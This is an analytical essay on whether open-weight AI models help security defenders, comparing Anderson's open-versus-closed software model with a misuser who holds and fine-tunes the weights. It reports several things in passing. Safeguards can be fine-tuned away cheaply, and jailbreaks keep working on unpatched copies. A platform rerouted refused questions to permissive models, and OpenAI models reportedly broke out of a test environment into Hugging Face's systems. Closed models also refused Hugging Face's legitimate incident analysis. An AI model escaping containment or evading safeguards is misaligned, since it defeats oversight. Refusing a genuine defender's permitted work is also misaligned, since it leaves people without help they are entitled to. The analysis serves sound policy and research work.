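# Who is the defender when the person holding an open-weight AI model is the one misusing it

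## Open-weight models and the claim that openness helps defenders

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only by sending requests to a service that its developer controls. Many companies that build or use AI argue that open weights improve security. They point to open source software, whose code outsiders can inspect and repair. Critics answer that developers cannot control a model once it has been downloaded, so someone who means harm can remove its protections. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use the word "defender" for different people.

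### What a holder of the weights has

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. During training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in its predictions. The weights then hold everything the model has learned, so a file containing them and a fairly small program to do the arithmetic are enough to run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights pays only for the computers to run them.

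A holder is anyone who has a copy of the weights that they can run and change. Holders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. This changes the model's weights and behaviour, and takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

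Developers can give people access to a model while keeping its weights private. They can offer it only through an app, let customers' programs send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues to list five properties that set downloadable weights apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use. The benefits and dangers on this list have a common cause, which is that users hold their own copies of the weights. A developer who lets a hospital run a model entirely on the hospital's own machines, for example, gives up the power to switch that copy off.

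Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

The term "open source" usually does not fit open-weight models, though people often use it for them. Open source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers wrote. A reader can find the line that causes a fault, understand the mistake, fix it and send the correction to everyone else. Nobody wrote a model's weights, and nobody can read them as they would read source code, because a list of billions of numbers does not show which of them produce a dangerous answer. Researchers learn about a model largely by running it and watching what it does. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights also withhold the training code and data. Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions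 to Llama as well. An argument that reasons from open source software to open-weight models has to account for these differences.

### Roles and threat models

The developer trains a model and decides whether to release it. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, stores the files for others to download. A deployer is an organisation that runs a model or program for its own purposes and suffers if it fails, such as a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers. A misuser is a person who uses a model to harm others, against the developer's intent. A third-party defender protects people or systems that a misused model could harm, and may have no connection with the model. Examples include a volunteer who maintains widely used software and a health agency that watches for outbreaks.

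One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. A bank that downloads a model is both holder and deployer. A misuser who downloads a model is also a holder, with the same powers over their copy as the bank has over its own. A misuser of a closed model is only a customer, whose account the developer can close.

Security engineers set out such relations in a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, who protects it, who the adversary is and what the adversary can do. For example, a company that sells goods through a website wants to protect its customers' records and keep the site running, and its own staff do the protecting. The adversary is a stranger on the internet who can send the web server any request, as often as they like. If the server program is open source, the stranger can also study every line of it for mistakes. The stranger cannot log in to the machine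 or alter the program on it, and the purpose of the attack is to gain that power.

Under this threat model, published code helps both parties. The attacker reads it, and so do the company's staff, other companies that run the same program, and independent researchers. When one of them finds a flaw and the program's maintainers publish a correction, the company installs it, and the attacker cannot keep the flaw open. People have long disputed whether publishing code favours the company, and the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed that under idealised conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Both sides could assume that whoever runs the program wants it fixed.

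### Safeguards and control of the running copy

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are part of the weights. Others are separate programs, or decisions by the developer's staff, and work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls.

| Safeguard | How it works | Does the developer need to control the running copy? |
|---|---|---|
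| Filtering of training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training, so that the model learns less of it | No. The gap in knowledge goes with the file, though a holder can try to fill it with further training |
| Refusal training | Training rewards the model for declining harmful requests, including requests in disguise | No. The habit of refusing goes with the file, and a holder can fine-tune it away |
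| Unlearning | Special training suppresses harmful knowledge that the model already has | No. A holder can often undo the suppression |
| Input and output filters | A separate program reads requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones | Yes. A holder can run the weights without the filter |
| Monitoring of use | The developer looks for signs of misuse, including patterns across requests that look harmless singly | Yes. Requests to a private copy never reach the developer |
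| Account bans | The developer cuts off a customer | Yes. A holder needs no account |
| Correction or withdrawal | The developer changes the model for all users at once, or shuts it down | Yes. Holders choose whether to adopt an update, and nobody can recall the copies |

In CBS News' October 2026 article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control how a person deals with the helper, he said, while others let people take it home and do as they please. He called the safeguards on an open-weight model "effectively meaningless". That is about right for filters, monitoring and bans, since a holder can leave all of them out, but it is too strong for measures inside the weights. Bengio and colleagues conclude that these measures are much easier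 to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, but they also report that data filtering shows promise against tampering, and that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove anything. They worry about the few who are highly motivated. Hosting platforms can hinder casual misusers by taking down a dangerous model, but a determined misuser can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

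Anthropic's account bans show how much a developer can do while it controls the running copy of its model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In May 2026, one of the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to enhance the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Staff traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location because Anthropic does not offer its service in their countries. The company banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude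 AI* noted. Anthropic could investigate only because the request passed through its own service. If the scientists had run an open-weight model at their institute, its developer could not have blocked the request or cut off their access.

The same case also shows the limits of this kind of control. The platform's operator regained access within days, then changed the software so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic also banned a user who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, but the ban could not affect the self-hosted model that the user ran on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic says it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. Those figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries the company does not serve, so they are not a count of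 prevented harms.

### The July 2026 letter and its two arguments

By 3 August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to counter any move to ban or limit open weights on safety grounds. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position: Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. The prediction is imperfect, since OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although Anthropic did not.

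Most of the letter concerns economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers who do not depend on a single supplier. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their case on security takes up two paragraphs and combines two arguments that are better considered separately.

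One argument for openness is that open weights let a broad community of researchers and developers examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the models. Microsoft and the other signatories cite open source software, which in their view "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". In this argument, the flaw is in the model, and the defender is a deployer who wants a model without it, helped by everyone who looks for flaws and publishes repairs. The same threat model applies to web server software. Bengio and colleagues give the argument qualified support, saying that a larger pool of people makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely but does not guarantee it. Finding a flaw is also not enough, because a repair protects nobody until holders of the model adopt it.

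The other argument is that attackers on computer networks already use advanced AI, so the people who guard those networks need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Here the defender is a security team at a bank, a hospital or a software company, which uses the model as a tool to protect its network. The team is a third-party defender in relation to the attacker's model, because repairing its own copy does not change the attacker's copy.

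An incident in the same month, July 2026, supports the capability argument. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. The refusals denied a genuine defender help while it was responding to an attack. The attack also came from a closed developer's models, which supports the signatories' point that closed models are not inherently safe. But one incident cannot establish how the benefits of general release compare with its harms, since an attacker can download the same open models.

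The two arguments also lead to different policies. A government that is unconvinced by the inspection argument could still accept that security teams need strong models, and might then favour giving vetted teams access over publishing them for everyone. Conversely, a small open model may benefit greatly from public scrutiny but be of no use for defending a network.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive answered three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models,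 open and closed, before release. He does think open weights potentially carry a higher risk of misuse, because guardrails are very difficult to apply, use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. These reasons match the table above.

In the statement, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic case but rejects two claims about security. In response to the inspection argument, he denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He also denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main worry is biology. The signatories made a slightly weaker claim, that defenders need comparable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more from the same release. But they need the stronger claim to show that general release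 improves security, so his objection is fair. It is also limited, because he disputes only that openness necessarily has these benefits and wants testing to settle the matter for each model.

NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reported that Yann LeCun, the former head of AI at Meta, has accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed and stay in control. Commercial interest is a reason to check both camps' arguments, but it doesn't show which camp is right.

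Neither the letter nor the reply applies the web server comparison to the case that most worries the critics. The company in that example could defend itself because it controlled the program the attacker wanted to subvert. Someone who misuses a downloaded model controls the program themselves and doesn't want it repaired. This leaves open who can act as the defender and what they can still do.

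## Why open source code helps attackers and defenders equally in theory

The company in the web server example benefits from published code only if its own side gains at least as much from reading it as the attacker does. Supporters of open source used to quote the programmer Eric Raymond's line that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". Opponents answered that hackers could study the code just as closely. Ross Anderson gave a mathematical argument that openness helps both sides equally in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), which he revised in 2005 as *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He defined open and closed systems as differing only in how hard it is to find and fix a security flaw.

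### How testing lowers the failure rate

Anderson used a reliability-growth model, which describes statistically how a system's failure rate falls as testers find flaws and developers remove them. Engineers developed these models for software failures in general, but they also work for flaws that let an attacker in.

Suppose a program contains many flaws and testers try inputs at random. Flaw i has a failure rate Eᵢ, which is roughly the chance that it shows itself in an hour of testing. A flaw that takes 100 hours to appear on average has a rate of 0.01 an hour. The chance that flaw i survives t hours of testing is

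e^(−Eᵢt)

so the 100-hour flaw has a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

Once developers remove a flaw, it causes no more failures. A flaw that survives keeps causing them at the rate Eᵢ. The program's expected failure rate after t hours is therefore the sum, over all its flaws, of each flaw's rate multiplied by its chance of survival:

E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt)

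Anderson's main text prints this sum without the first Eᵢ, but his appendix includes it, and the result depends on it.

Each flaw's chance of survival shrinks exponentially, so one might expect the program to become almost perfect quickly. It improves much more slowly because the flaws differ so much in difficulty. After 10,000 hours of testing, a flaw with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours has almost certainly gone, and on average it adds only 0.00000005 to the hourly failure rate. A million-hour flaw is almost certainly still there, but it shows itself so rarely that it adds only 0.000001. A 10,000-hour flaw adds 0.000037, far more than either. Most of the remaining risk comes from flaws whose mean time to failure is close to the amount of testing so far. With ten times as much testing, the risk shifts to flaws that are ten times rarer. If there are about as many of those, the total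 failure rate falls by a factor of ten, which gives

E(t) ≈ K/t

Here K is a constant that reflects the quality of the code before testing. Anderson derives the same result in an appendix by treating the flaws as a continuous spread, with density K/E at failure rate E. The sum becomes the integral of E × (K/E) × e^(−Et) over all values of E. The two Es cancel, and the integral is K/t. A program with K = 10 has about 23 flaws in every tenfold range of failure rates.

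Anderson credits Bishop and Bloomfield with proving in 1996 that a failure rate proportional to 1/t is the worst case. He and his colleagues Brady and Ball later argued that this is also roughly the rate to expect. They used ideas from statistical mechanics, and Anderson only sketches the argument. It applies when the number of tests is much larger than the number of flaws originally in the program, but much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

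The formula explains why mature software improves slowly. With K = 10 and t = 10,000 hours, the failure rate is 0.001 per hour, or one failure every 1,000 hours. Halving that rate takes another 10,000 hours of testing, as much as the program has already had.

### Why the difficulty of finding flaws cancels out

An attacker looking for a way in is effectively another tester who keeps the results private. K/t is then the rate at which the attacker finds flaws that the defenders' testers missed.

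Suppose the vendor withholds the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Attackers then need λ hours to do what would take one hour with the source, so their rate of success falls from K/t to K/(λt). With λ = 5, it falls from 0.001 to 0.0002 an hour, or one success every 5,000 hours. This is the intuitive case for secrecy, and it is correct if the testers had the source throughout their 10,000 hours.

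The testers may have worked without the source too. In that case each flaw's chance of survival is e^(−Eᵢt/λ), and 10,000 hours of testing achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the source. Someone who could read the code would now find flaws at a rate of K divided by t/λ, which is λK/t, or 0.005 an hour. The attackers cannot read the code, so they find flaws at one fifth of that rate:

(λK/t) × (1/λ) = K/t

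The result is 0.001 an hour, the same as for the open program, because secrecy has slowed the attackers by a factor of five but also left them five times as much to find.

| Did testers have the source? | Do attackers have it? | Testing, in hours with the source | Attackers' rate of success per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| No | No | 2,000 | 0.001 |
| Yes | No | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
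| No | Yes | 2,000 | 0.005 |

The open program and the fully closed one are equally hard to break into, but the closed one still contains about 16 more flaws (K multiplied by the natural logarithm of λ). If someone leaks its source code, attackers can find flaws five times as fast. Opening the code early also makes more work for the vendor's staff, who must fix the extra flaws to reach the same reliability. Anderson thought that avoiding this work might sometimes justify staying closed.

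Commercial vendors' staff can test with the source while attackers lack it, but Anderson thought this advantage would soon wear off because outside testers, who also lack the source, eventually do far more of the testing. If staff test for a hours with the source and outsiders for b hours without it, attackers succeed at a rate of K/(λa + b), where λ is how many times harder each flaw is to find without the source. Suppose 50 employees and 20,000 outside testers each work for 1,000 hours, and λ is as high as 100. Then λa is 5 million and b is 20 million, so the attackers' rate is only about a fifth lower than it would have been with the source open to everyone. A vendor whose product has few outside testers would keep much more of the advantage.

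Anderson compared his result to a theorem in economics, which holds that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions of radio spectrum have raised very different sums because small departures from those conditions have large effects. Anderson likewise wanted people to look for the conditions that favour open or closed software, and did not claim that the two are equally secure in practice. His result is compatible with the security advantage that Microsoft's letter claims for open source software, but it gives no general reason to expect one.

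### What the result assumes

In his proof, Anderson assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply and that the flaws are independent and identically distributed. He also assumes that testers find flaws at random, that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it, and that fixed flaws never return.

The assumption of immediate fixes requires that whoever finds a flaw reports it, the maintainers write a fix, and whoever runs the program installs it. The mathematics combines these steps into one event, in which a test finds a flaw and the number of flaws falls by one. This describes a real system only if whoever runs the system wants it fixed and the fix reaches the copy that the attacker is trying to break into, two further conditions that Anderson does not list. In the formula, t counts only testing whose results reach that copy, so t stops growing for a copy that nobody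 patches.

Anderson discussed people who had reasons to leave flaws unfixed. He wrote that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that police and intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while. Some vendors kept quiet until television publicity forced them to act, and one spent a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. In these cases the finder or the vendor delays the repair, while the customer running the product would still want it. Anderson had no reason to consider an operator who prefers the flaw to remain, because the attackers he described were trying to break into other people's systems.

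### Slow repairs, hostile testers and rare flaws

K/t describes the long run, but attackers and defenders may move at different speeds in the short run. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the source code of Linux, an open source operating system, to see whether it is vulnerable. Checking Windows may take much more work because the attacker first has to build test cases. Openness gives the attacker a head start here, even if it helps defenders just as much later.

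Repairs are slow too. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Vendors delay because they have to test a fix before sending it to millions of customers. Customers delay installing it because an update can break a critical system, and Anderson accepts that waiting can be rational. At the time, most attacks on networks used flaws that already had a patch. He therefore suggests that these delays might be the dominant factor in network security, which would make the period before equilibrium more important than the equilibrium he calculated.

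An hour of testing also finds more flaws when the tester is hostile. Anderson wrote that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried Star Trek in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. If attackers' hours count for more than testers' hours, the defenders' total hours understate how much searching the system will face. Anderson noted that in many cases hostility might only change λ, but the students suddenly increased both the number and the determination of attackers.

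Differences in testing may also explain why, in Anderson's figures, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If every user contributed equally to testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson guessed that Linux made up the difference through better initial code, more effective testing, or both.

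His example of a million flaws departs further from the ideal. Each flaw has a mean time to failure of a billion hours, so anyone looking for one particular flaw would almost certainly never find it. But an attacker needs only one of the million, and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 of the million flaws, so the chance that these include the one the attacker has found is about one in a thousand.

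K/t does not hold here because the flaws are all equally rare. In the ordinary model, testing removes the easy flaws, and the rest are harder for attackers to find. In this example, even a million hours of testing leaves attackers almost as likely to succeed as before. λ does not cancel either, although Anderson does not say so. Hiding the source with λ = 5 would reduce the attacker's rate from 0.001 to 0.0002 an hour. The defender would also find only 200 flaws instead of 1,000, but that would hardly matter when almost a million remain in either case. Openness helps both sides equally only if the defenders' searching makes the next flaw harder to find.

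### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla tested that condition against a public database of vulnerabilities. He followed two closed-source releases, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open-source ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If testing was using up the flaws in a release, people should have found fewer of them as it aged, but he found no statistically significant decline in any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years.

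Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about publishing flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it, even with a fix, leads to attacks on everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case, society pays for a period of secret attacks, C_priv, and then for the public attacks as well. Publishing is worthwhile only if

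p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones for publishing it to do more good than harm. With a nearly inexhaustible supply of flaws, that chance is close to zero, and publishing an unexploited flaw is almost always harmful on balance. Rescorla noted that a vendor could avoid this problem by fixing flaws without disclosing them. A closed vendor might be able to hide a security fix in a routine update, but an open source project generally cannot, because anyone can read the change.

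Rescorla himself gave several good reasons to treat the conclusion cautiously. The database was of poor quality. He had no measure of how hard people were searching, so a steady rate of discovery could mean that flaws were getting harder to find while more people looked. He limited his argument to the routine publication of new flaws of familiar kinds, and he pointed out that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) challenged the idea that two people rarely find the same flaw.

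Rescorla's data do not clearly contradict K/t either. Suppose a program received ten times as much testing before release as it gets in its first year on the market. K/t predicts that its failure rate will fall by only 9% in that year. A change that small could easily be missed in a few dozen vulnerability reports that arrive irregularly. Anderson read the data as consistent with very slow improvement.

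The best evidence that the supply of flaws shrinks as people find them came from OpenBSD, an open source operating system whose developers make security a priority. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried to answer Rescorla with better records, tracing each reported flaw through the project's complete history to find when it had entered the code. Among flaws already present in the version released in May 1998, the number reported fell from 58 in the first half of the next seven and a half years to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, much as in Anderson's formula. The decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws.

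Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD records to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that the number of remaining vulnerabilities was falling in both, but that current developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The quality of new code matters because software keeps growing, and Anderson expected newly added code to dominate a program's reliability. A project can fix its old flaws and still be no safer if it adds new ones at the same pace.

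Other projects do not show the same decline. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and smaller numbers for the web servers Apache httpd and Tomcat. They found no evidence that developers were fixing fewer flaws over time. Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2020), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, studied widely used software in Debian, a large collection of open source programs built around Linux, and found that fixing flaws did not seem to slow the discovery of new ones, even in stable releases.

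One difficulty is that all these studies count discoveries, which depend on effort. Neuhaus and Plattner found that the number of people contributing fixes to Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching OpenBSD or how skilled they were, so the decline in discoveries there might partly reflect waning interest. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) raise the same problem in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* and instead measure how long flaws last, which they consider less sensitive to effort. Across 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open source projects, the average flaw stayed in the code for about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the browser code behind Google Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption. Anyone could have read this code during those years,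 so publishing code does not guarantee that either side will find flaws quickly. The evidence as a whole supports a slow depletion of flaws in some well-maintained projects, but not a general rule.

AI has recently made searching for vulnerabilities much faster. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that its team had found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called 271 "an extraordinary number". Mozilla claimed that the defects are finite and that developers can finally find them all.

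In Anderson's ideal model, faster searching favours neither side in the long run. A tool that makes flaws a hundred times easier to find has the same effect as opening the source when λ is 100, and its effects cancel once testers and attackers have both used it. Mozilla's hope depends on a different spread of flaws. If AI let the defender do the equivalent of ten billion hours of searching in the earlier example of a million equally rare flaws, only about 45 would remain. The defender would win because no flaw takes more than a billion hours to find on average. Under K/t, there are always rarer flaws for the next tool to find.

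Mozilla cites as evidence for a limit that its team has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. That is encouraging, but a search reveals only flaws the tool can detect, so the 271 fixes cannot show how many harder ones remain. A better test would be whether stronger models find few additional flaws in the same code. Mozilla also acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as the tools can find them.

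## What changes when the holder of the weights is the misuser

Mozilla could make Firefox safer by fixing 271 flaws because Firefox users want the fixes and install them. The inspection argument for open weights relies on the same cooperation. The table below compares the web server from the earlier example with two open-weight models, one that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests and one that contains a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted and that only a secret trigger activates.

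| | Open source web server | Open-weight model with safeguards | Open-weight model with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | The company's records and website | People whom a misuser could harm with the model's help | The organisation that runs the model, and its customers |
| Who defends? | The company, the program's maintainers and outside testers | The developer until release, then mainly third-party defenders | The organisation that runs the model, and anyone who examines the weights |
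| Who attacks? | A stranger on the internet | A misuser who holds a copy | Whoever planted the backdoor |
| Who controls the running copy? | The company | The misuser | The organisation that runs the model |
| Who wants the flaw fixed? | The company | The developer and the possible victims, but not the misuser | The organisation that runs the model |

A company that runs a server program controls it and wants its flaws fixed, as does an organisation that runs a backdoored model. A misuser also controls a copy of the model, but benefits from any flaw in its safeguards. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* assumes that developers fix flaws as soon as testers find them. A slow software vendor may take a few months to fix a flaw, but the assumption never holds for a misuser's copy.

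### A copy that nobody patches

Anderson's formula helps show the size of the difference. He did not apply it to AI models, so the following calculation illustrates the argument and does not estimate the safety of any real model.

Any kind of request that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse, usually called a jailbreak, counts as a flaw. Before release, testers spend t₀ hours looking for jailbreaks, and the developer removes each one they find. Someone who then tries requests at random will succeed at a rate of K/t₀. With K = 10 and t₀ = 10,000 hours, that is 0.001 successes an hour, or one every 1,000 hours.

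After release, the public tests the model for another 90,000 hours, and the developer publishes a corrected version each time someone finds a flaw. A bank that installs every correction now has a model with 100,000 hours of testing, so its failure rate has fallen to 10/100,000, or 0.0001 an hour. The misuser installs none of the corrections, so that copy still has only 10,000 hours of testing and its failure rate is still 10/10,000, or 0.001 an hour.

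The misuser can also read about the flaws that public testers found, all of which remain in the frozen copy. Testers find flaws at an average rate of K/t, so between t₀ and a later time t they find K ln(t/t₀) flaws on average.

| Total hours of testing | Patched copy: failures per hour | Frozen copy: failures per hour | Flaws found since release that still work on the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
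| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 23 |

If testers publish the jailbreaks they find, the misuser doesn't have to search for one, and a single good jailbreak is enough because it will keep working. Rescorla worried about a similar risk in software, where publishing a flaw exposes everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Those users can end the danger by updating, but the people threatened by a misused model can't update the misuser's copy.

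The difficulty of finding flaws no longer cancels out either, because easier searching helps defenders only when it leads to repairs. Suppose someone invents a tool after release that finds jailbreaks five times as fast. The misuser's rate of success against the frozen copy rises from 0.001 to 0.005 an hour. The bank faces the same tool, but its developer's testers can use it too, and repairs for the flaws they find reach the bank's copy.

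Real jailbreaks may not follow K/t. Anderson assumed that flaws are independent and never return, but training a model to resist one jailbreak might block several related ones or bring back an old one. These effects would change the figures for the patched copy but not for the frozen one, because nobody is retraining it.

### Changing the weights instead of searching for a flaw

The calculation still makes the misuser's task look much harder than it is. Someone who downloads a model already has the power to alter the program, but the calculation assumes they must first gain it, like a stranger attacking the company's server.

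K/t does not account for that power. Testers remove flaws one at a time, but a holder can fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests and helpful answers until it stops refusing. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could be enough. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) put the cost of dismantling safeguards at under $200. Each of these is a trivial effort compared with the 1,000 hours of searching in the calculation.

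Developers are trying to make removing a model's safeguards slower and more expensive. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this is the most developers can hope for, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only one person needs to strip a model of its safeguards, because that person can share the result with many others who could not have done it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is evidence of serious, large-scale misuse, but it does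 not show that text models have given similar help to people planning weapons or cyberattacks.

Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio also let people run compressed models on ordinary computers.

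### What the developer can no longer do

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed an update to the copies people already had.

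The developer of a closed model can monitor its use to catch individual misusers and learn from their attacks. If a customer finds a jailbreak, the developer may notice it in the records and block it for everyone. When someone attacks a private copy of an open-weight model, only the misuser learns from the attack. The developer also cannot ban the misuser or trace a harmful use back to its source. Tse and colleagues add that a closed provider can attach hidden marks to text or images so that others can recognise them as AI-generated, whereas someone running the model locally can leave the marks out.

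This loss of visibility also makes the debate harder to settle. If few people report serious misuse of an open-weight model, such misuse may be rare or may be happening where nobody can see it.

A developer who publishes weights therefore has to do most of its protective work before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed models with the same dangerous abilities, because they cannot rely on later controls to reduce the risk. In the calculation above, this means that t₀ matters much more.

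The developer keeps some influence through its next model, because a misuser who wants the new model's abilities has to remove its safeguards first. This helps if each generation's safeguards are harder to remove than the last, but the misuser's old copy will keep working.

Even people who want to repair an open-weight model have less to work with than open source programmers. Nobel and colleagues argue that when the developer has withheld the training data, outsiders cannot confidently contribute a correction because they cannot predict how it will affect the model's behaviour. An organisation that finds a deep flaw may have to ask the developer for help, much as it would with a closed model.

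### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Supporters of openness can also appeal to a principle from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knew how the system worked, so that security would depend only on the key, a secret number or word that users can change whenever they like. The designers of a good cipher can publish every detail of how it works without enabling an enemy to read the messages.

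The developer of a closed model protects its servers with passwords and other credentials, which serve as secret keys. It can change them if someone steals them, and it can cancel a customer's access. Someone who has downloaded a model needs neither credentials nor access from the developer. The misuser has the weights and the program that runs them and can alter both, and the model's refusals do not depend on anything the misuser lacks. Kerckhoffs showed why a system with a secret key can stay secure when everything else about it is published, but his principle gives no reason to expect this of a system without a key.

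The principle is still a useful warning to developers, who should assume that misusers know exactly how the safeguards work, so keeping the training method secret is not a dependable defence.

A developer could try encrypting the weights. But the model cannot run until something decrypts them, and if that happens on the misuser's computer, the decryption key has to be there too.

### Copy protection

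Sellers of software, music and films have faced the same problem for decades. Security researchers call it a man-at-the-end attack, in which the adversary owns the receiving machine and can inspect, run and change whatever is sent to it. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the PC's owner as the "enemy" from the seller's point of view.

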